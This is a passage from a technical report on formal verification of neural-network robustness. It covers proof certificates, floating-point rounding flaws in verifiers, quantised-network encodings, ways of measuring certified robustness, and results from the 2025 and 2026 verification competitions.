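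Ordinary testing can miss errors of this kind. In the verification competition, a wrong "unsatisfiable" is normally detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench, described in the first section, avoids this problem because its builders planted the adversarial points, so any tool that answers "unsatisfiable" on one of those regions is wrong even if every other tool gives the same answer. A verifier can also include checks for its own errors. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it has calculated. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but passing these checks does not prove that there are no errors.

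### Proof certificates

A solver can output its proof for another program to check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf contains a proof that one linear program is infeasible.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that for every leaf without a solution, some multiples of the constraints add up to a contradiction. The list of these multiples is the certificate. Here every equation has zero on its right-hand side and every variable has a lower and an upper bound, so the contradiction is an equation whose left-hand side is negative for all values within the bounds.

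In the example network with δ = 0.4, the leaf with both neurons active has these equations:

x1 + x2 − s1 = 0

x1 − x2 − s2 = 0

s1 − h1 = 0

s2 − h2 = 0

h1 + h2 − yB = 0

Adding the five equations gives 2·x1 − yB = 0. In this leaf, x1 is at most 0.4 and yB is at least 1, so the left-hand side is at most −0.2 and the equation cannot hold. The certificate is the list of multipliers used in the sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

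The search tree in the previous section had three leaves, and each leads to the same contradiction, 1 ≤ 0.8:

| Leaf | Combined equation | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| First inactive | h1 + h2 − yB = 0 | 0 + 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Both active | 2·x1 − yB = 0 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2 + h2 − yB = 0 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.2 |

The leaf with the first neuron inactive needs one more step. The second neuron has no fixed state there, so no linear equation gives h2 ≤ 0.8. The bound follows from s2 ≤ 0.8 because a ReLU's output never exceeds a non-negative upper bound on its input sum. Isac and colleagues store such steps as lemmas. The lemma here records the multiples that prove s2 ≤ 0.8 and names the ReLU rule the solver applied. The rule must come from a list agreed in advance.

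Marabou can tighten many thousands of bounds during a search, and storing a proof of each would take too much memory. It therefore keeps only two lists of coefficients for each variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. When it derives a new bound from existing ones, it combines their lists, so the new list always refers directly to the bounds that the query and the case splits supply.

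The checker then goes through the tree:

- At the root, it compares the constraints with the original query.
- At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive states of a ReLU in the query.
- At each lemma, it confirms that the step follows one of the permitted rules.
- At each leaf, it adds up the equations and confirms the contradiction.

This requires no search and no division, so the checker is much simpler than the solver and less prone to rounding errors.

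Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" on 113 of the 180 queries, and its proofs had over 1.46 million leaves. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the query. The check failed at 77 leaves, 55 of them in a single query. They passed all 77 to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's answers despite the errors in its proofs.

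The 5.7% does not reflect every drawback of producing proofs. Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs of the bounds they tightened. Marabou's preprocessing stayed on but ran before proof production started, so the certificates do not cover it. The proof can also be exponentially large, as explained earlier.

With certificates, the user has to trust the checker instead of the whole solver. A checker that uses exact fractions would reject any supposed proof for the networks of Zombori and colleagues, because a satisfiable formula has no valid certificate. It would still accept a correct proof for the example network at δ = 0.496, even though the rounding program has an adversarial point there.

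### Rounding in the deployed program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for adversarial points in regions that MIPVerify had called robust. They trained small image classifiers to resist attacks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each classifier they picked 32 test images that MIPVerify had verified, then proceeded in three steps:

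1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just called its region robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less would have changed the answer.
2. They used MIPVerify to find a point in this region where the correct class had almost its smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels of that point, keeping it inside the region, until rounding in the deployed program changed the label.

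Jia and Rinard repeated this for five programs that compute the same convolutional layers in different ways:

| Program | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

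The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but introduces more rounding error, accounts for 32 of the successes. The same network can therefore have an adversarial point when one program runs it but not when another does.

Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each reference image to make the proof as fragile as possible, so these results do not mean that a quarter of verified test images are vulnerable. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out this limitation in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* and report adversarial points for unaltered test images. They exploited rounding in the certifier itself, which can make the certified distance slightly too large.

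An incomplete verifier may be safer in some cases, because the slack in its relaxation could absorb small errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions. However, Jia and Rinard could still mislead CROWN with a network they had designed.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separated errors in the deployed program from errors in the verifier. Murray examined a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The certifier, which is not an SMT solver, uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the reference class's lead can shrink per unit of distance. It certifies an input if the lead there is greater than L·δ. In the example network, the lead at (0, 0) is 1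 and L is 2, so the test certifies that input for every straight-line distance δ below 0.5.

For most networks L is an overestimate, which gives the certifier some margin for error. Murray nevertheless found false certificates for all three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used. In single precision, the 7-digit format, these occurred only at distances from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, an attack found none among the certified test images.

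Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing, but adding small values to large ones makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, and an attack found adversarial points for 24 of them. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates for a clothing-image classifier and 370 for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the attack can miss adversarial points.

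These results suggest that rounding rarely matters at useful distances for an ordinary network from a trusted developer. They don't support the same conclusion for a network from an attacker who wants it to pass verification. The attacker may not need to control the input, because Murray describes attacks in which a hidden behaviour appears only when the program adds numbers in a certain order or runs at a certain precision.

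Most current tools do not account for this. According to Murray, α-β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV all assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward, which protects its own calculations from rounding error.

### Allowing for the program's rounding errors

Verifying a slightly larger region than the claim covers, such as δ = 0.1 for a claim about δ = 0.09999, accounts for rounding error only if the extra margin comes from a proven limit on that error. Jia and Rinard warn that simply adding a small margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error depends on the network and can be much larger than the margin.

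Murray calculates such a limit for every input in the region and requires the reference class's lead to exceed L·δ by at least that much. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. A developer who can test the network before deployment can run it at higher precision, measure the actual deviation, and use the result to tighten the limit.

The cost is that the certifier accepts fewer inputs. Murray measured the percentage of test images that a tool both certified and classified correctly, and compared the method with GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that can also allow for rounding:

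| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, single precision | The same, with measurements | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

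GPUPoly used a different, smaller region, so the useful comparison is between columns for the same tool. When rounding was taken into account, Murray's method lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, while GPUPoly lost almost all of its certificates on three of the four datasets. Neither tool lost any in double precision. Murray's method certified nothing on the networks with deliberately enlarged errors, which is sound but not informative.

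The guarantee still has limits. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been formally proved correct. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which some accelerated programs do not follow.

### Encoding the machine's exact arithmetic

The remaining option is to put the program's actual arithmetic into the query. This is easiest for networks that use integer arithmetic, which involves no rounding as long as the values stay within range.

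In a binarised network, weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1, and a neuron outputs the sign of its sum. Suppose a neuron has inputs a, b and c with weights +1, +1 and −1, and let "true" stand for +1. Its sum is positive exactly when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" are true, so its output is

(a and b) or (a and not c) or (b and not c).

Writing every neuron this way turns the network into a Boolean formula, which an ordinary satisfiability solver can handle without arithmetic. Jia and Rinard point out that verification of such networks is sound and complete, but the developer has to train and deploy a binarised network to use it.

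Quantised networks store each value in a small, fixed number of bits, often as an integer that represents a multiple of some step. A solver can represent each value as a bit-vector, a list of true-or-false variables, and describe addition, rounding and overflow exactly as the processor performs them. However, a single multiplication becomes a large Boolean circuit.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, express the same bit-level behaviour as a mixed-integer program instead. Their encoding solved significantly more queries than the bit-vector solvers on most of their benchmarks. Where both succeeded, it took about a tenth of the time.

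A proof for one precision does not carry over to another. Jin and colleagues cite work by Giacobbe and colleagues showing that verifiers for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised versions. The example network at δ = 0.4 shows why. Suppose the program rounds each input to the nearest multiple of a step and then calculates exactly:

| Step | 0.4 becomes | Highest yB | Query |
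|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | unsatisfiable |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | satisfiable |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | satisfiable |
| 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.75 | unsatisfiable |

The coarsest and finest versions are robust, but the two between them are not. A developer who compresses a verified network therefore has to verify the compressed version separately.

Jia and Rinard suggest using quantisation to remove rounding errors from an otherwise floating-point program. Suppose every neuron output is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each exact sum is then a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the program's error is always less than half that spacing, rounding its result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With s₀ = s₁ = 0.1, for example, rounding corrects any error below 0.005. Different programs would then compute the same values, and a proof about the exact network would apply to all of them.

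For ordinary floating-point networks, a verifier needs to know the order of every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that ONNX files do not contain enough detail to determine this order. The few existing studies therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and give it to a software verifier. Murray reports that Manino and colleagues' benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but that the verifiers solve few of its queries.

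Even a successful proof of this kind applies only to the program it describes. The order of additions can vary between runs on parallel hardware, and Zombori and colleagues point out that the number of possible orders can be exponential. A verifier would have to cover all of them, or the developer would have to fix the order and give up some speed.

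## Measuring a classifier with robustness queries

One robustness query covers one region. To measure a whole classifier, a user runs the query with the same δ around many test inputs and counts how many are proved robust (unsatisfiable), refuted (satisfiable) or undecided.

### The robust share of a test set

Suppose a user runs 100 queries, and the solver proves 60 inputs robust, refutes 25 and times out on 15. At least 60 of the regions are robust, and at most 75 are, because 25 contain an adversarial point. The robust share of the test set therefore lies between 60% and 75%. With n inputs, p proofs and r refutations, the limits are

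p/n ≤ robust share ≤ 1 − r/n.

The gap between them is the undecided share. A faster solver or a longer time limit can narrow it.

If the verdicts are correct, these limits are certain for the 100 inputs tested, but another 100 inputs would give somewhat different counts. If 60% of all inputs were robust, the robust share of a random sample of 100 would typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points. With a sample of 10,000, the typical difference would be about half a point.

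A classifier can have a high robust share and still be useless. For example, a network that gives every image the same label is robust everywhere. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and the solver proves robust. With ten equally common classes, this constant network has a certified accuracy of 10%.

### How timeouts distort comparisons

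Certified accuracy treats every timeout as a failure. Data in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues show how much this can matter. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first two columns of percentages below come from the report, and the last two follow from its timeout counts.

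| Images and δ | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit | Timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
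| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 29.5 |

In the first pair, the standard network leads by almost six points if timeouts count as failures, but the two networks are practically level if the user leaves timeouts out. The solver timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wide network and 6.6% for the standard one, so the wide network could still be more robust. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well.

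Leaving timeouts out would be harmless if undecided inputs were robust as often as decided ones, but there is little reason to expect that. Attacks find many counterexamples quickly, while proofs often need a long search. The 2026 competition included 200 queries about two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the tools gave very different pictures of the same queries:

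| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Limits on the robust share | Timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 63.5% to 83.5% | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 52% to 83.5% | 76% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 44% to 84.5% | 74% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0% to 83.5% | 0% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that tries a gradient-based attack and then bound propagation, without case splits. It found as many counterexamples as the winner but did not prove robustness for any query. If its user left out the undecided queries, the networks would appear to have no robustness. But the limits in the fourth column are all compatible, so someone with all four sets of results can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

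If the lower and upper limits on the robust share conflict, at least one answer is wrong. In the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV answered "unsatisfiable" on 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries, which would make the robust share at least 95%. But α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, which would make it at most 85.5%. The two verifiers must therefore have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, they penalised exactly 19 of NNV's answers, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0. Without the tolerance, they penalised none, although they still credited α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples.

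### The robustness radius

A count at one δ hides differences between inputs. At δ = 0.1, an input that is robust up to 0.09 and one that is robust only up to 0.001 both count as refuted. An input's robustness radius is the distance up to which the network keeps the label, and the binary search described earlier brackets it.

A timeout leaves both ends of the bracket unchanged. Suppose the solver proves robustness at 0.2, finds a counterexample at distance 0.4 and times out at 0.3. The user can still try 0.25 and 0.35. If the query at 0.25 is unsatisfiable and the one at 0.35 is satisfiable, the radius lies between those two numbers, and the user should report both. Over a test set, the average of the lower ends is a lower bound on the average radius, and the average of the upper ends is an upper bound.

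The brackets also give the robust share at any δ without further queries. An input counts as proved if the lower end of its bracket is at least δ, as refuted if the solver has found a counterexample within δ, and as undecided otherwise. For example, the robust share of Reluplex's five ACAS Xu inputs is 100% at δ = 0.025 and 60% at δ = 0.05.

Averaging only the finished searches can mislead. In the MNIST experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, an average over the 185 finished images would describe only those that Marabou handles quickly. In the earlier comparison of Reluplex with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the unfinished searches tended to involve more distant adversarial points, so leaving them out would probably have made the average distance too low.

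### What solvers could decide in 2026

The 2026 competition is the broadest test of current tools. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the main track's 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks. The time limits totaled 132 hours per tool and ranged from about 20 seconds per query for short sentences to an average of 20 minutes per query for the largest image network.

On each benchmark, the organisers added up each tool's points (10 for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one) and rescaled the totals so that the best tool received 100. The 1,080 queries about sentences, almost a third of all queries, therefore counted no more than the 12 queries of the smallest benchmark.

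The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 queries (94%), finding 1,182 satisfiable and 1,982 unsatisfiable. SuperSimple found 1,007 satisfiable and 544 unsatisfiable, which is 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the work in a modern solver evidently goes into proving queries unsatisfiable.

Not all of the queries concerned classifiers. Some concerned controllers, power grids or database systems. The results of α,β-CROWN on the main classification benchmarks were:

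| Benchmark | Parameters | Region | Seconds per query | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | box around reworded sentences | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | δ = 1/255 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | not stated | about 100 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
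| Dist Shift (digits) | 342,000–855,000 | slanted versions of a digit | 300 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | small camera movements | about 210 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000–1.1 million | not stated | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | δ = 1 to 15 brightness levels | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | not stated | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
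| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | not stated | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training (photographs) | not stated | δ = 1/255 to 8/255 | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixels | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's queries are. α,β-CROWN solved every query on VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 unsolved on ViT, whose networks are about 2,000 times smaller. The ViT networks are vision transformers, which are harder to relax because they contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs. The traffic-sign networks use binarised layers, and no tool proved any of their queries unsatisfiable.

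On ViT, the tool ACT reported all 200 queries unsatisfiable, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. However, the team that built the benchmark had removed images on which an attack succeeded, and warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its ViT result may be correct, but the absence of counterexamples is weak evidence for it.

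The table measures solvers, not classifiers, because the benchmark designers chose queries for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a simple bound-propagation method could prove robust. For the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen included three queries per network on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. A robust share computed from these rows would be a poor estimate of the share for ordinary test images.

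### SMT methods and branch and bound

No general-purpose SMT solver entered the competition in 2025 or 2026. The solver Z3 took part only as a component of SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs. Z3 reads the region's limits from the property file and compares the estimated outputs with the property. SobolBox's developer describes its unsatisfiable answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

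NeuralSAT represents the SMT tradition most directly, because it uses the DPLL(T) design with learned clauses. It finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, while α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won both times. The 2025 figures are for the scoring without tolerance:

| Tool and year | Queries | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Not solved correctly | Of these, penalised |
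|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2025 | 2,699 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 124 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 209 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 | 2,699 | 1,055 | 1,382 | 262 | 5 |
| NeuralSAT, 2026 | 3,373 | 998 | 1,639 | 736 | 94 |

Penalties explain part of NeuralSAT's fall. It received 86 on SafeNLP, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero even though it solved 963 of the 1,080 queries. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples together with wrong answers, so the penalties may not all be for false proofs. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on all 94 penalised queries, it would have scored about 1,866 points instead of 1,725.5 and overtaken PyRAT, which came third with 1,813.6. It would still have been far behind α,β-CROWN's 2,344.

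The ranking does not show that clause learning is a bad idea. NeuralSAT also uses bound propagation, and α,β-CROWN has its own way of learning from refuted cases. The two tools also differ in many other ways, including how much their developers tune them. NeuralSAT's developers run it on every benchmark without tuning.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, took second place in 2026, solving 3,108 queries with no penalties. It too relies on bound propagation and branch and bound. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

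α,β-CROWN solved 95% of queries in 2025 and 94% in 2026, but the main track had grown by eight benchmarks. The new benchmarks included ViT, traffic signs and certified training, which account for 108 of α,β-CROWN's 209 failures in 2026. Individual benchmarks are also difficult to compare across the years because the queries changed. On SafeNLP, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries both times but found 647 satisfiable in 2025 and 662 in 2026.

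Progress since 2010 is much clearer. The method that Pulina and Tacchella introduced that year never handled networks with more than about 20 hidden neurons. The networks in the CORA benchmark have 1,750, and α,β-CROWN settled 152 of the benchmark's 180 queries with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in at most 116 seconds per query, although Reluplex had needed hours for many of them in 2017.

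### Inputs near the boundary

Each proof covers only the region around its reference input, no matter how many queries the solver settles. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that the usual way of measuring robustness is therefore misguided. Their argument is based on boundary points, where local robustness fails for every positive δ. Every classifier that uses more than one label has such points, which also make label comparisons useless in global queries.

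One example is a classifier that reads a single number. After training on five examples, it switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training example is 0.7, so queries around the five examples are all unsatisfiable for any δ below 0.0054, but a query around 0.6946 is satisfiable for every δ. In experiments with binarised networks, a satisfiability solver always found two inputs that differed in a single feature and received different labels.

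From this, Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and they name the verification competition as a prime example of the mistake. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a proof of local robustness applies only to the input it was made for. In this report's example network, (0, 0) is robust at δ = 0.4, even though (0.5, 0) lies on the boundary and is not robust at any δ.

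The useful measure is the share of the inputs a classifier will receive that lie close to a boundary. Suppose the inputs to the one-number classifier are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share within δ of the boundary is then 2δ, which is 1% at δ = 0.005 and 10% at δ = 0.05. Boundary points exist in both cases, but the classifier is much more reliable under the smaller changes. One can estimate the share of inputs near a boundary from a random test set.

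Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate such an estimate and object that it depends on the distribution of the inputs. A test set covers a negligible part of all possible inputs, the inputs the classifier receives in use may differ from those in the test set, and unlikely inputs can still occur. This is a serious limit because, although each verdict is a proof, generalizing from the tested inputs to all others is statistical and fails if the test set is not representative.

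A user can avoid that step by running a query on each input as it arrives, if the solver is fast enough. The classifier can also abstain when it cannot guarantee a robust label. Izza and Marques-Silva mention earlier work that trains networks to do this. Abstaining near the boundary puts a buffer between the classes, so two nearby inputs no longer need to receive conflicting labels.

### Small regions and activation patterns

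Verified regions are often so small that they contain no other realistic input. If someone writes the same digit again with a stroke shifted by one pixel, some pixels change from almost black to almost white. The new image lies outside a box with δ = 0.1 around the first image, so a proof for that box does not cover it. The regions in the MetaRoom benchmark represent camera movements, but these are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

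Small regions are still useful against an attacker who makes changes people cannot see, but much less useful for showing that a classifier will handle new inputs correctly.

Researchers have proposed defining a query's region by neuron states instead of distance. A developer looks for a pattern of active and inactive neurons that most training inputs of one class share. The query then covers every input that produces the pattern, however far it is from any training input. Such a region can contain many unseen test inputs, which the developer can count.

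In the example network, the query replaces the limits on x1 and x2 with the conditions s1 ≤ 0 and s2 ≤ 0, which make both neurons inactive. Then yB = 0 and yA = 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. The proof covers the reference input (0, 0). It also covers (−1, 0) and (−1000, 0), which no useful box around (0, 0) would include.

Not every pattern gives a proof. When both neurons are active, the network labels (0.4, 0) as A and (0.6, 0) as B, so the developer would have to add more conditions. A pattern also reflects what the network has learned, including its mistakes. If the network confuses some 4s with 9s, images of both digits may share a pattern, and a proof that they all receive the label 9 would confirm the wrong label for the 4s.

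### Distance and similarity

A region defined by a limit on each pixel does not match what people regard as similar, as explained in the counterexample section. But a solver can also work with regions defined in other ways. Three benchmarks from 2026 define regions by the kind of change that might occur in use.

Dist Shift connects a digit classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a given digit. The solver varies the second network's inputs, so a small region of those inputs corresponds to a family of plausible images. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 queries and proved 64 of them unsatisfiable. Each proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and real handwriting may slant in other ways.

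MetaRoom starts from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take as the camera moves. The query covers every combination of values within those ranges, which includes every view along the movement but also many images that no camera position would produce. An unsatisfiable answer is therefore valid for the real views, but a counterexample may be an impossible image.

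SafeNLP has the same difficulty with sentences. Each query covers the smallest box that contains many rewordings of a sentence, each converted into 30 numbers by a language model. The classifier has to recognise, for example, that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Of the 1,080 queries, 662 were satisfiable, but a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The share of refutations could be high partly because the boxes include regions that correspond to no sentence.

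### Accuracy and ease of verification

A developer can improve the measured result by training a network to be easy to verify. Training for the networks in the certified-training benchmark included a penalty based on interval bounds. The penalty grows when the bounds allow a wrong label somewhere in the region, so training favours weights that keep the bounds tight. The resulting proofs are as valid as any others, but the penalty can reduce accuracy on unmodified images.

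The two standard-width CIFAR-10 networks suggest how large this effect can be. Training for δ = 8/255 instead of 2/255 made verification easier, reducing the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%.

Certified accuracy reflects this loss, because it can never exceed ordinary accuracy, but comparing two networks requires using the same δ for both. The 66.0% and 35.5% in the first table are not directly comparable, since each network was tested at the δ it was trained for. At 2/255, the network trained for 2/255 has the higher certified accuracy, because α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% for it and the network trained for 8/255 cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. At 8/255 the order could be reversed, and finding out would require rerunning the queries for the network trained for 2/255 with the larger region.
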